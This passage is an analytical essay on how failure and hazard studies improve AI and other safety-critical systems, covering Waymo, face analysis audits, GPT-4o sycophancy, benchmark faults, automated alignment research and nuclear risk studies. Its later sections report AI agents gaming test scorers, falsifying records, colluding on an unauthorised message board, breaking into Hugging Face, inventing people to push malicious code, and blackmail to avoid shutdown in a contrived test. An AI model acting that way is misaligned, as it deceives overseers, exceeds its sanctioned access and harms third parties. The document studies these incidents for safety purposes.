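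People also leave many minor crashes unreported, while Waymo must report its own. Unless researchers correct for this, Waymo will look worse than it is. This may partly explain why the IIHS found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix and 71% fewer in Los Angeles, but only 35% fewer in San Francisco. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids using mileage by comparing the mix of crash types across all the companies that report to NHTSA. It still has to deal with differences in reporting, and it can't show whether any company's crash rate is lower than human drivers'.

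Streetsblog USA raises a different objection, that the average human driver is too low a standard. The average includes people who are drunk, speeding or looking at their phones. Suppose, with invented figures, that impaired drivers cover 5% of all miles and crash ten times as often as everyone else. The average rate is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.45 times the rate of unimpaired drivers. The objection therefore matters most where Waymo's advantage is small. A car that crashes 81% less than average would still crash 72% less than an unimpaired driver, but a 35% reduction would shrink to 6%.

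### The school bus recall

In late 2025, Waymo recalled its cars because some had driven past stopped school buses with flashing red lights and extended stop signs. The recall was a software update, which Waymo said had reached the whole fleet by 17 November. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that a year later NHTSA began investigating whether the update had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after 17 November.

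Those incidents show that the update did not eliminate the failure, but not whether the failure became more or less common. Waymo's cars had driven 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025 and passed 200 million in February 2026. At that pace, they would drive more miles in the year after the update than in all the years before it. Most of the incidents could therefore have come after the update even if the rate had fallen. To find out whether it fell, NHTSA would need to know how often the cars encountered a stopped school bus in each period.

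The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* says that Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions. Crash-rate comparisons would therefore miss the failure, although a child could have been crossing in front of the bus. Because the cars share software, a single flaw can also affect the whole fleet. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles for entering closed freeway lanes and for not staying stopped when police signalled.

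### What explains the hazard studies

In 2018, Uber had no safety plan for its self-driving cars, even though they kept to mapped routes, could obviously kill people and exposed the company to lawsuits. A limited task, visible harm and liability are therefore not enough to make a company study hazards, though they do make such studies easier. Engineers can list many of the situations a car will meet, and police and insurers already record what happens when people drive.

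Reporting duties best explain the studies by outsiders. Researchers were analysing collision reports from California's test programme by 2017, and NHTSA's order later let them count crashes across companies. The duties explain less about what companies do internally. *Waymo Safety Methodology* dates Waymo's published framework for hazard analysis to 2020, a year before the federal order. Waymo and Uber had similar tasks and legal risks, so much of the difference between them probably came from their management. The car industry also had decades of experience with methods such as FMEA.

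The effect of liability is harder to judge, because it can encourage a company both to prevent accidents and to hide evidence of them. American law reduces the incentive to hide evidence by barring lawyers from using NTSB reports in lawsuits for damages. Uber gave the investigators detailed sensor data and video from the car. AI developers have little reason to be as open with outsiders who can't offer them that protection.

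General-purpose AI systems share some of these features. They can cause serious harm, and a developer that runs one model for millions of users can spread a single flaw as widely as Waymo can. Some developers now have to report serious incidents. But these systems have no bounded task, and much of their harm is hard to see. If a chatbot gives someone bad medical advice, the person may never connect it with their illness, and the developer may never hear about it. Developers also don't publish how much their systems are used for each purpose, as Waymo does with its mileage, and records of how often people make the same mistakes are rare.

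The fictional medication tool is closer to a driverless car. It has one task, the hospital can count every list, and a wrong dose can injure a patient. The hospital could also measure a human baseline by checking how often lists written by its staff are wrong.

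## How failure studies have led to repairs

After the Tempe crash, Uber repaired its driving software, and its own simulation suggested that the new version would have braked much earlier. Other developers have also improved their systems after someone studied how they fail, but some of those systems would have improved anyway. A failure study earns credit for a repair if three conditions hold:

- Somebody measured the failure before the repair.
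- There is evidence that the study led to the change.
- Somebody measured the failure again afterwards, in the same way.

Suppose a hospital reports that its medication tool got 40 of 60 medication lists wrong for patients with kidney disease, and a new version gets 12 of 60 wrong. The report deserves much of the credit if the supplier added a kidney check that the report recommended, but it may have contributed nothing if the supplier only switched to a newer language model, as it does every year.

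### Face analysis

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three commercial programs that label a face as male or female. They collected official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and a dermatologist classified each person's skin type. The table shows the percentage of faces that each program mislabelled:

| Program | All | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
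|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Microsoft's program mislabelled about one face in 16 overall, but it mislabelled one in five women with darker skin and no men with lighter skin. A customer who saw only the overall figure would not have known about this difference.

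Poor photographs could have caused some of the gap, because the European pictures tended to be sharper and more uniform. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked separately at the 437 South African members, whose photographs were consistent in quality. The programs still mislabelled 24% to 36% of the women with darker skin, and Microsoft's program mislabelled none of the other South African members.

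Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing*. IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, the company behind Face++, had all released new versions within seven months of the first audit. The new versions' error rates for women with darker skin were 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points lower, and none was above 17%. They also tested systems from two companies that the first audit had not named, Amazon and Kairos, which mislabelled 31.4% and 22.5% of women with darker skin, respectively.

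This comparison rules out the possibility that the whole industry had solved the problem by 2018. It can't show how much of the improvement came from naming the companies. For that, researchers would need to calculate

effect of naming = change at named companies − change at unnamed companies

Nobody tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so it is unknown how much their error rates changed. Amazon's rate did not improve if it was already 31% in 2017, but if it was 50%, it fell by about 19 points without the company being named, slightly more than the smallest improvement among the named companies.

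Buolamwini and Gebru chose Microsoft and IBM partly for their large investments in AI and their market share, rather than at random, and such companies may repair their products faster. But this does little to explain the gap with Amazon, which is also a large company. The audit probably prompted at least some of the repairs, given their timing and the concentration of the gains among women with darker skin.

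Both audits used the same photographs, which Buolamwini and Gebru had offered for download. A company could have adjusted its program to those 1,270 faces, so the second audit is weaker evidence about how well the new versions worked on other faces.

### Sycophancy in GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, but it also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks that it carried out before release:

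| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Tests on fixed sets of prompts | Generally good, including on behaviour |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Safety tests | Focused mainly on harm by malicious users |
| Hands-on testing by staff | Some testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | Not part of the release process |

OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance. When the testers' doubts conflicted with the good results from users, OpenAI acted on the user results, a decision it later called wrong.

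The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. One of them rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The trial with users relied partly on the same kind of feedback. If people tend to approve of answers that agree with them, such a trial will favour a sycophantic model for the same reason the training did.

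OpenAI finished releasing the GPT‑4o update on a Friday and saw by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, to let behavioural problems block a release even when other results look good, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it had also promised to change its training methods.

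OpenAI removed the faulty update by restoring the old version, but its monitoring after release deserves more credit for this repair than any systematic failure study. OpenAI's account gives no rate of sycophantic answers before or after the repair, so it doesn't establish whether the promised tests made later models less sycophantic. Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) have since measured repairs of this kind, reporting in *A3* that an automated agent reduced sycophancy and other failures in language models. Their result shows that developers can measure and reduce sycophancy, but it is not evidence about OpenAI's changes.

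### Faulty benchmarks

Sometimes a failure study finds the fault in the test rather than in the AI system. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects. A model writes a fix, and automatic tests check whether it works. Developers had used the benchmark widely since August 2024, but progress had slowed. The top score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

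OpenAI examined 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required the fix to be written in a particular way, so they rejected many fixes that worked.

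About 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark, are faulty. If no model could solve them honestly, even a perfect programmer would score only 83.6%, barely above the best score at the time. Much of the apparent slowdown could therefore have come from the tests. OpenAI also found that the models' training data included some of the problems or their solutions. A model trained on a published solution can reproduce it and pass an unfair test that a better programmer would fail.

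The 59.4% does not apply to the other 362 problems, because OpenAI chose problems that a model often failed. Choosing problems this way efficiently finds tests that reject correct answers, but it is likely to miss tests that accept wrong answers, since a model would seem to solve those problems easily.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch from SWE-bench Verified to SWE-bench Pro, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the older benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken too. The first audit changed OpenAI's recommendation, but the new benchmark may be no better than the old one. At least 16.4% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified are known to be faulty, and the full share could be higher because OpenAI audited only the problems that o3 had trouble solving.

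Stanford HAI's *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025) describes how Sanmi Koyejo, Sang Truong and their colleagues have tried to reduce the work such audits take. They use statistics to find questions that unusually many models get wrong. A language model then examines those questions and explains which ones a person should review. In one benchmark, the scoring program had rejected "5 dollars" and "$5.00" when the correct answer was "$5".

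Across nine benchmarks, 84% of the questions the method flagged had real faults, so reviewers would waste little time. This figure, called precision, does not measure how many faulty questions the method missed. The method could miss a question with a wrong official answer if most models make the same mistake.

Correcting a benchmark's questions can change how models rank. In one comparison, revising the benchmark moved DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest place to second. According to Koyejo, most benchmark developers accept that they need more reliable tests, but many hesitate to commit to maintaining them.

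### Named failures as feedback for agents

MAST's repair experiments lacked a comparison with feedback from someone who had read the failed runs without a taxonomy. In July 2026, some of the same researchers provided one, with language models doing the reading. Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them*, also argue that each agent system needs its own list of failures, because no general list can anticipate its roles, tools and subject matter. Their method, AdaMAST, builds one in four steps:

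1. Language models read a sample of the system's traces and identify the agents' roles and recurring problems.
2. They propose named failures of three kinds, which concern the whole system, one role or the subject matter.
3. They merge duplicates and remove failures that the traces do not support.
4. Four language models independently label further traces. If their average kappa is below 0.75, the method revises the list and tries again.

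A program can then use the list to improve the agent system by repeatedly rewriting the system's code and testing each new version. Before each rewrite, the program receives the names of the failures found in earlier runs, with quotations from the traces. On a set of olympiad mathematics problems, one named failure was that a coordinating agent combined conflicting answers from different parts of the system. In the program's next successful version, the system's answer checker, which had previously only passed or rejected answers, also raised the scores of answers it confirmed.

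The table compares this method with the same program using free-text criticism from a language model:

| Test | Problems | Original system | With free-text criticism | With named failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive programming | 132 | 20.8% | 26.0% | 32.7% |
| Olympiad problems | 655 | 84.6% | 87.9% | 91.9% |
| Science and engineering questions | 40 | 21.3% | 35.0% | 42.5% |
| Mathematical theorems | 30 | 39.0% | 60.0% | 65.0% |
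| Reasoning about numbers in text | 30 | 80.3% | 88.2% | 91.7% |

Searches that used named failures did better in all five tests. The olympiad result is the most precise because it comes from 655 problems that the program had not used to choose between versions. If the answers are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the 4-point advantage runs from about 0.7 to 7.3 points. This interval does not include chance variation in the search itself, which Cemri and colleagues ran only once for each method on this test.

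The evidence that a tailor-made list beats a general one is weaker. The olympiad score was 89.5% with MAST, the general list, and 91.9% with AdaMAST, the tailor-made one, a difference small enough to be chance. Cemri and colleagues also had a programming agent check its own work for failures as it repaired software. It solved 25 of 50 problems without such checks, 30 with free-text criticism, 34 with MAST and 35 with AdaMAST.

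Higher scores alone don't show that particular failures became less common, so Cemri and colleagues also tracked the named failures during the olympiad run. By the ninety-second version, 12 of the 28 had stopped appearing, and the total weighted by severity had fallen by 23%. But the number of failures per version had hardly changed, because the remaining ones appeared more often. Language models produced these counts, and a list of failures can distort their judgement. In a separate experiment, models that had to check a run against every item on the list became worse at predicting whether it had succeeded, expecting failure too often.

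### Automated repair of ten failures

An AI system can also search for repairs itself. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 this task for ten kinds of failure, including deception, sycophancy and obeying disguised harmful requests. They call these alignment failures because the model behaves in ways its developers do not want.

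For each failure, five copies of Claude worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods and tried them on small models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each trial trained a model for about 30 minutes on one processor. Three to five benchmarks then measured the failure again, and the copies used the results to plan their next attempts. They never saw the test questions, and another copy of Claude checked every method for forbidden shortcuts before it was tried.

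The researchers measured the improvement on each benchmark as the share of the gap to a perfect score that the method closed:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A method that raises a model's score from 0.4 to 0.85 closes 0.45 of the 0.6-point gap, or 75%. Chen and colleagues combined the results across benchmarks with a geometric mean, which falls below the ordinary average when results are uneven. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third has an ordinary average of 63% but a geometric mean of 43%.

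According to Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. The experiments measured each failure before and after a known change, so they meet all three conditions for giving the work credit, but only in small research models, not in products people use.

The automated researchers also outscored 28 people with experience in AI safety on all seven failures for which the people proposed methods. The comparison was uneven because each person could spend up to eight hours on an idea but could not revise it after seeing results. Claude's score was the best of about 150 attempts, so it overstates Claude's performance. Chen and colleagues treat the result as a reason to divide the work, with people choosing the tests and refining the most promising methods that the AI finds.

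A monitor found that the copies of Claude cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method in the hope of a higher score by chance. None of the methods Chen and colleagues selected came from these attempts. They warn that a system that tried harder to hide its cheating could manipulate the tests without the monitor detecting it.

Some repairs probably also damaged other abilities. The share of prompts on which a model followed every instruction fell for all ten selected methods, and for five of them it fell by 9.5 to 12 percentage points. The researchers' check would usually reject a method only if the fall exceeded about 11 to 13 points. Anthropic states in its summary of the study that the fixes did not degrade the models' capabilities, but this check could rule out only a large loss.

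### Repairs beyond the measured cases

The main objection to all these repairs is that developers may fix the cases in a test without fixing the cause. Suppose 30 of the hospital's 40 wrong lists for kidney patients involve the same five drugs, and the supplier corrects the doses of those five. A second test on the same 60 patients would find only 10 wrong lists. Patients who take other drugs that the kidneys clear would be no safer, because the tool still doesn't account for kidney function. A held-out test, using cases that played no part in the repair, could reveal this.

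Chen and colleagues found that the objection is correct when a repair is judged on only one benchmark. In one experiment, the automated researchers worked on prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it processes. They closed 70.9% of the gap on the benchmark they were trying to improve. On two other benchmarks that measure the same failure, their method closed 2.0% of the gap on one and made the model worse by 11.9% on the other.

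Three teams tried to stop models from obeying disguised harmful requests, each working on a different benchmark. All three improved their scores on their own benchmarks, but their best methods produced almost no average change on benchmarks they had not seen. Some rejected methods had only taught the model to refuse more often, and one model answered only 6% of harmless requests.

Repairs that had to satisfy several varied benchmarks generalized much better. For all ten failures, the leading method also improved the score on a held-out benchmark. The selected methods kept their gains on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also reduced the failures in most conversations with an AI auditor that invented new situations. These results are good evidence that the models had learned more than the test questions.

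The results on held-out benchmarks are weaker evidence that the repairs removed the causes, because Chen and colleagues deliberately chose benchmarks that test the same mechanism as the original ones. For example, they treat lying under pressure as different from lying on instruction, and a repair for one might not work for the other. For power seeking, the held-out cases were new games from a benchmark that the automated researchers had already used.

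Success on the benchmarks can also overstate how much safer a model has become. On average, the best methods closed 85% of the gap for deception on the benchmarks. The auditor scored deception from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst, and gave one of the least successful methods 8.1, a mid-ranked method 5.4 and the winning method 5.7. The difference between the last two is within the margin of error, so the winning method's extra progress on the benchmarks led to no measurable improvement in the audit. The test is demanding because the auditor records the worst behaviour in each conversation, but a score of 5.7 still indicates a lot of deception.

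In an experiment closer to a commercial product, Chen and colleagues used the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 to repair an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The repair closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full training. But Sonnet 5 had chosen its methods using the same kind of audit that measured the result, and there was no independent check, so part of the gain could come from fitting the audit.

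*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) describes a more serious version of the problem. Automated research could look convincing but contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI systems detect, so developers would wrongly believe that a new model was safe. Chen and colleagues chose failures with established benchmarks partly to reduce this danger. However, held-out tests do not protect against failures that nobody has thought to measure or that are too rare to appear in them. Chen and colleagues also did not check whether their repairs last through extensive further training on other tasks, so a developer who used one would need to repeat the held-out tests after each later stage of training.

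## How hazard studies change what people believe about risk

Repairing a system and changing people's beliefs about how dangerous such systems are can each happen without the other. Hazard studies affect beliefs in four main ways. They can identify a hazard that people had not considered. For example, the hospital's analysts might discover that approved medication lists sometimes go out of date before patients leave. Studies can also measure how often a hazard occurs, which in this case could be 3 in every 1,000 lists. They can change priorities, so the hospital may fix the approval process before it improves the tool. Finally, they can change what staff must report. The hospital may, for example, ask nurses to log every change of treatment after approval.

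A hazard study can make people aware of a hazard or change their estimate of how often it occurs, and these effects need different evidence. One well-documented case is enough to identify a hazard but is little evidence of its rate. A study can also identify a real hazard but state its rate with far too much confidence, as happened with nuclear power.

### The Reactor Safety Study

In October 1975, the United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the Reactor Safety Study, also known as WASH-1400. Earlier regulators had no realistic figures for the chance of a serious accident. Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400*, describes a rule that an advisory committee proposed in the late 1940s for the empty zone around a reactor:

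distance in miles = 0.01 × √(power in kilowatts)

A reactor of 250,000 kilowatts would need a zone of 0.01 × 500 = 5 miles. The rule did not use probabilities, and the committee defended it by pointing to how little was known. Regulators later required designers to protect plants against a list of "credible" accidents, such as the rupture of a major cooling pipe. A 1957 study estimated alarming consequences for a worst-case accident but could not determine how likely such an accident was.

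Engineers at General Electric had started trying to calculate such probabilities in 1953 by breaking a disaster into a chain of small malfunctions and mistakes. They gave up on realistic figures within eight months. They had trouble imagining all the ways a reactor could fail, and none of the company's statisticians or engineers understood both reactors and statistics.

The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, tried again in 1972. Norman Rasmussen of MIT and Saul Levine of the commission led a team of more than 50 people. *The Reactor Safety Study*, by NRC historian Thomas Wellock, says the project cost $3 million and that some officials hoped to use it to prove reactors safe.

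The team's event trees branched at each safety system, depending on whether it worked, and its fault trees estimated how often each system would fail. The frequency of one path through an event tree is

frequency of the first fault × chance that each safety system on the path fails

The Reactor Safety Study identified small losses of coolant, along with operators' mistakes, as significant contributors to the risk of a meltdown. An engineer who prepared only for large pipe breaks would miss the risk from small leaks, which can be greater because leaks happen more often. To use invented figures, suppose a large pipe breaks once in 10,000 years of reactor operation and a small leak occurs once in 1,000. If emergency cooling fails one time in 100 in both cases, large breaks will damage the core once in a million years and small leaks once in 100,000.

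The study met harsh criticism. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* lists complaints about unsound comparisons with other risks, incomplete data, flawed calculations and too little peer review. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* (1977) challenged the government's use of the study as evidence that reactors were safe. In 1978, a review committee appointed by the NRC and led by the physicist Harold Lewis praised the study's method but called some of its calculations "indefensible". It especially criticized the executive summary, which presented very low accident probabilities in a soothing tone and ignored their uncertainty.

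The NRC accepted these findings in early 1979, disowned the summary and told its staff to use the method with caution. One official remembered a "chilling effect on the staff". But in *Nuclear Reactors*, a television interview on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, Lewis said his committee had recommended using the method much more widely, to direct research and regulation towards the weakest points. He doubted the rates but thought the study could still help regulators set priorities.

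Reviewers disagreed about whether the study overstated or understated the risk. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argues that the study's figures understated the risk by a factor of less than four at worst, and most likely overstated it. The paper draws on reviews from the Electric Power Research Institute, which power companies fund.

Two months after the NRC's decision, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost coolant through a small opening, the operators misread what was happening, and part of the core melted. The commissions that investigated the accident called for more risk assessment, and the study's reputation recovered.

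The accident supported the study's list of hazards but not its estimate of one core meltdown in about 20,000 years of reactor operation. American commercial reactors had by then run for a combined total of roughly 450 years, so the study implied about a 2% chance of a meltdown in that time (450/20,000). The accident is only weak evidence that the estimate was too low, because the core melted only partly and a rate calculated straight after an accident tends to be too high. People trusted the study again mainly because it had listed the right hazards.

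By 1982, the NRC's chairman was calling risk assessment important for licensing, new designs and choosing what to inspect. In 1995, twenty years after the study, the NRC issued a policy statement endorsing the method. The accident would have alarmed regulators even without the study, but the study had already given them a method for deciding what to look at next.

### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 while taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. In each task, an agent must use a particular weakness in a program to obtain a hidden code. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the agents' full ability. It intended the agents to work alone and without open internet access.

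On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis of the agents' behaviour, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The table gives the main figures from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026):

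| Measure | Approximate figure |
|---|---|
| Agents that used an unauthorised message board | 1,200 |
| Messages and files they posted | More than 70,000 |
| Agents that took part in the attack | 700 |
| Share of agents in the attack that ran on an unreleased research model | 95% |
| Transcripts in which an agent had falsified part of the record | 7% |

The remaining agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI had released. All the falsified entries that METR found were small trials.

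Investigators also revised the agents' apparent motive. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for test answers in Hugging Face's data. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents had found a general way to cheat within four hours. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the scorer to also check how they had obtained each code. They attacked another company to get around this check, which OpenAI's version of the test did not include.

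OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) emphasizes agents looking up solutions more, although it also describes their reasoning about the scorer. The difference affects the remedy, because protecting the answers better could stop agents from stealing them but would not stop an agent that already has the answer and wants to make it look honestly obtained. On either account, the agents were trying to pass a test and had no apparent wish to harm Hugging Face.

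Some tasks could not be solved as instructed, and this seems to have driven much of the behaviour. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other task:

(0.93/198) / (0.07/700) ≈ 47

A team may know about a hazard without influencing the people who decide whether to stop. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents began leaving one another notes in May, and an internal team noticed some of this activity late that month. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using an improvised message board, but on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. The leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not realise how significant the message board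 was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. Similarly, the people who trained Uber's operators knew about jaywalkers, but the software could not predict their paths.

### Limits of the investigation

METR's team of three spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, six of which were close to ones METR had already published. OpenAI asked for the seventh. OpenAI also chose the period to be investigated, which excluded the first message boards in May and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's research systems. The team did not examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether OpenAI's planned repairs would work. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report,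 but METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report says so.

The team had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so it needed AI agents to read most of them. These readers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. They made errors that the team missed for some time, and they sometimes adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. METR found no sign that the readers had lied but could not rule it out. The counts of agents and messages are probably more reliable than the accounts of motive, which depend more on how a reader interprets the agents' written reasoning.

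A LessWrong commenter, responding to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, criticised OpenAI for taking credit for an independent investigation after imposing restrictive terms. The commenter wanted a law compelling AI companies to accept investigators with the access and independence of the NTSB. METR has itself called for wider inquiries that would trace misbehaviour back to specific training runs, work that could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR also admits that its worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in influenced some of its decisions about the report.

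The figures also can't be turned into a rate for AI agents in general. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had found the message board and been on it for at least four hours before the attack quickly joined in. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If it launched 30,000, for example, the 700 attackers were about 2% of them.

Neither figure comes from independent trials, because one agent found a way in and hundreds of others copied it. Statistically, the attack is closer to one event than to 700. It is strong evidence that agents can organise themselves in this way, but it is little help in estimating how often they will.

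### The UK institute's 122 runs

On 28 July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered a similar problem in its own work. Agents had to solve a security challenge on two simulated computer networks that AISI was running. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet that affected or targeted real people and organisations.

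In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented people to support its request and altered its earlier activity when someone challenged it. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI had deliberately given the agent internet access, so it had not broken out of its test environment.

Because AISI counted every run, readers can calculate rates. Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from a single run, so the other nine runs must have involved Mythos 5, an Anthropic model:

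| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5% to 15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 5% to 14% |

The 19 actions came from 122 runs. Because AISI reported the number of runs, it can repeat the exercise after a repair and see whether the rate has fallen. The other five models had 44 clean runs, which are too few to rule out misbehavior in several runs out of 100.

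The confidence intervals assume independent runs, but the runs were not fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with instructions and accounts that later agents found and used. If only four of the nine Mythos 5 runs would have gone wrong without this help, the evidence for a difference between the two named models would be much weaker. Counting actions instead of runs would make the problem worse, because one agent took most of the 19 actions in a single sustained effort.

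The 8% figure was also measured under unusual conditions. AISI had disabled the developers' filters against hacking, had not told the agents what they must avoid on the internet, and had misconfigured some prompts so that the task seemed impossible by legitimate means. Seemingly impossible tasks don't explain all of the misbehaviour, since agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely the behaviour is in other settings, or when the agents understood that their actions were real.

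Out-Law, a legal news service, reports that some commentators suspected the incidents were a stunt to show off the developers' models. That suspicion fits AISI's report poorly, because AISI sells no models and the report describes AISI's own mistakes, including a decision about internet access that it had not revisited as models improved.

### Changes after the incidents

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful behaviour, on its latest models intended for release. When it published its report in August, its largest planned training run was still on hold. For any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it now requires automated monitoring of the model's written reasoning during all tests and reinforcement learning that involve tools. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm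 is false.

The breach only partly explains these measures, because OpenAI says it was also responding to the expected abilities of its next model, GPT-6 Astra. But its priorities seem to have changed. When OpenAI released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o in 2025, its safety tests had focused mainly on malicious users. In its later account of preparing Astra, OpenAI lists unauthorised action by the model itself as a danger alongside misuse by people.

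AISI changed its practice too. Its testers must now justify giving agents internet access, and it is introducing live monitoring and checks that each task has a legitimate solution. It published an update on its security changes on 1 October.

In Congress, the sponsors of the Stop Rogue AI Act cited the Hugging Face breach. Other bills are harder to attribute to the breach, because some of the drafting began before July. A citation is better evidence of influence than timing, but sponsors may cite the breach only to support a bill they already wanted.

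The main reporting duties for frontier AI predate both incidents. Developers that sign the European Union's code of practice must make an initial report within two days of learning about a serious disruption of critical infrastructure involving their model. The limit is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

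California's SB 53, passed in 2025, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Several kinds of incident count only if they cause death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the Hugging Face breach caused none of these. An incident also counts if a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Whether the breach qualifies on this basis is debatable. ExploitGym was designed to test hacking rather than deception, but the agents that falsified records were trying to fool an automatic scorer, not OpenAI's staff.

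An incident report under SB 53 must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a brief description and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. It doesn't have to include the number of model runs. If reports doubled from one year to the next, California might not know whether models had become more dangerous or developers had run them more.

### Incident databases

Public databases have the same gap on a larger scale. The AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020, collects reports of harm and near misses, largely from the press. It can show that a failure mode exists, how one failure led to another, and whether the same sequence has happened in several places. A hospital about to buy a medication tool could search it for accidents with similar products, and a single good match would be useful even if nobody knows how common such accidents are.

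Counts of entries are much less useful. The Hugging Face breach, which involved 700 agents, might count as one entry, and so might a single chatbot's error. Journalists also report some kinds of harm more readily than others. A rise in the count can come from more failures, more users, more reporters or a change in what the editors accept.

Researchers can learn something about missing incidents even without exposure data if two databases collect cases separately. Suppose one contains 60 incidents, another contains 40, and 20 appear in both. The second database has found a third of the cases in the first. If it finds a third of all incidents, the total is

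60 × 40 / 20 = 120

The two databases together hold 80 different incidents out of an estimated 120, so about 40 are missing from both. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations. If both databases rely on the same newspapers, they will share too many incidents and the estimate will be too low. The calculation also gives only a number of incidents, so the researchers would still have to divide by how much the systems are used to get a rate.

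### Contrived tests and ordinary use

People can also mistake a rate from an artificial test for a rate in ordinary life. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), each model managed email for a fictional company. The emails showed that an executive planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair in 96% of runs, and several other companies' models did so in about 80% of runs or more.

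The researchers had deliberately left the model few other ways to avoid being shut down. They said that the scenario was artificial and that they knew of no such behaviour in real use. Headlines about AI that blackmails people often gave less prominence to those conditions. The chance of blackmail in ordinary use is

chance that such a situation arises × chance of blackmail if it does

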